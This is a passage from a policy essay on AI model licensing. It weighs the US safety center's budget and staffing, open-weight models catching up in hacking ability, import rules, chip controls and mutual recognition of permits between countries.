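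On March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory with one that no longer required permission and relied mainly on labels warning users about errors. The first advisory did little lasting harm because it was replaced so quickly. While it lasted, companies had no clear way to comply and could not tell what they risked by ignoring it. The American controls of June 2026 had similar gaps, but because a binding order backed them, two products were taken off the market.

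### Who would do the reviews

In the United States, the obvious reviewer is CAISI, which recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to* (2026). IFP's figure for fiscal year 2026 is about $15 million, which includes part of a temporary loan.

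At $350,000 per person, $10 million would pay for at most 28 people, with nothing left for computers. In teams of five, they could complete about 20 reviews a year if each took 90 days. That would cover four major models from each of five developers, but not the 149 applications in the earlier estimate. The center's staff also have other work, such as writing standards and evaluating Chinese models.

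IFP estimates that the center needs $84 million a year for the tasks it already has, or $26 million for a minimal version. The president's budget request for 2027 is $27 million. None of these amounts would pay for deciding permit applications. Adding the 184 reviewers from the earlier estimate would cost another $64 million. The total of about $148 million is very small for the federal government, and less than half of what Larkspur would spend to train two models like L-3.

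Even so, Congress has moved slowly. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte to put the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). FedScoop reported that Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the center's funding to $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need. The committee's top Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, would have supported the amendment.

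The center also has problems that money would not solve. ABC News reports that its director lost the job within days of being hired in April and that the successor resigned after a few months. The center has also stopped publishing its research, and officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could influence its findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money. A licensing agency with these problems would struggle to convince a rejected developer or a worried public that it had based its decision on the evidence.

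Britain is the best evidence that a government can recruit such people. Its AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for it in October. Britain spends far more than the United States relative to its size. IFP calculates that the American center would need $850 million a year to match the British institute's share of total government spending. But the British institute tests models and advises on them, and cannot refuse a release. Its staff might find the work less attractive if they spent their time on deadlines and appeals.

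A law could apply at first to one or two of each developer's most capable models, and extend to more only when the agency has the staff. This would give the agency time to build the expertise that Schuett and colleagues call for.

### Developers abroad and published weights

Even a well-staffed American agency could not use permits to control developers outside its reach that never apply for them. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

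Suppose officials refuse to let Larkspur release L-3 because it is too good at hacking. If the gap stays the same, anyone will be able to download an equally capable model within about seven months of when L-3 would have come out. The refusal would give banks and hospitals that much time to repair their software, which could be valuable, particularly if they could use L-3 to find the flaws. After that, it would mainly deprive Larkspur's law-abiding customers of the model, so officials should reconsider a refusal when comparable weights become public. The gap could be longer for biology or other dangerous skills, and it might widen if developers of open models had been learning from the answers of the closed models that officials held back.

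A 90-day review would use up about 40 to 75 percent of a four-to-seven-month lead. Opponents conclude that permits would give China the lead. That would be true of a long review for every model, but much less so if officials began reviewing models during training, as *Certified Safe* proposes.

Relocating may not free a developer from a permit law. The EU's AI Act applies to any general-purpose model offered in Europe, wherever its developer is based. If an American permit law worked the same way, Larkspur could train L-3 in another country but would still need permission to sell it to Americans. Moving would make more sense for a developer that wanted to use its models internally or sell them elsewhere. A small country has less leverage, because a developer may decline to sell there.

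Import rules could extend the permit requirement to foreign services. Congress could bar cloud companies from hosting unlicensed models and app stores from distributing them. It passed a similar law against TikTok in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it, though President Trump then repeatedly delayed enforcing it. Most businesses would comply because they have assets and reputations to lose. But import rules would not stop someone in Ohio from downloading weights from a foreign website and running them at home, or a criminal abroad from using the same weights to attack an American hospital.

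Chip controls work earlier, by making it harder for a foreign developer to train a large model. They have no effect on weights that already exist, and less effect on developers that find ways to train with fewer chips. Guha and colleagues add that companies can redesign their products to fall just outside the controls. Nvidia did this in 2022, when it made a slower version of its leading chip for China within months of new American limits. The controls can lengthen the gap between closed and open models, but they don't help an official judge whether a particular foreign model is safe.

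*Mutual recognition*, where one country accepts another's approval, would mainly help developers that already obey the law. If Alder needed five national permits at $2.83 million each, it would spend about as much on applications as it had on training. With mutual recognition, it could apply once. Aviation authorities have long relied on one another's certificates, though after the 737 MAX crashes European officials insisted on doing more of their own checks.

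Recognition could also lead developers to apply wherever approval is easiest. The countries would need common minimum tests and the right to reject one another's decisions. Britain and the United States could probably agree on this, since their testing centers already cooperate. An agreement with China would be much harder, because each government would have to trust the other's reports about models whose weights it could not inspect.
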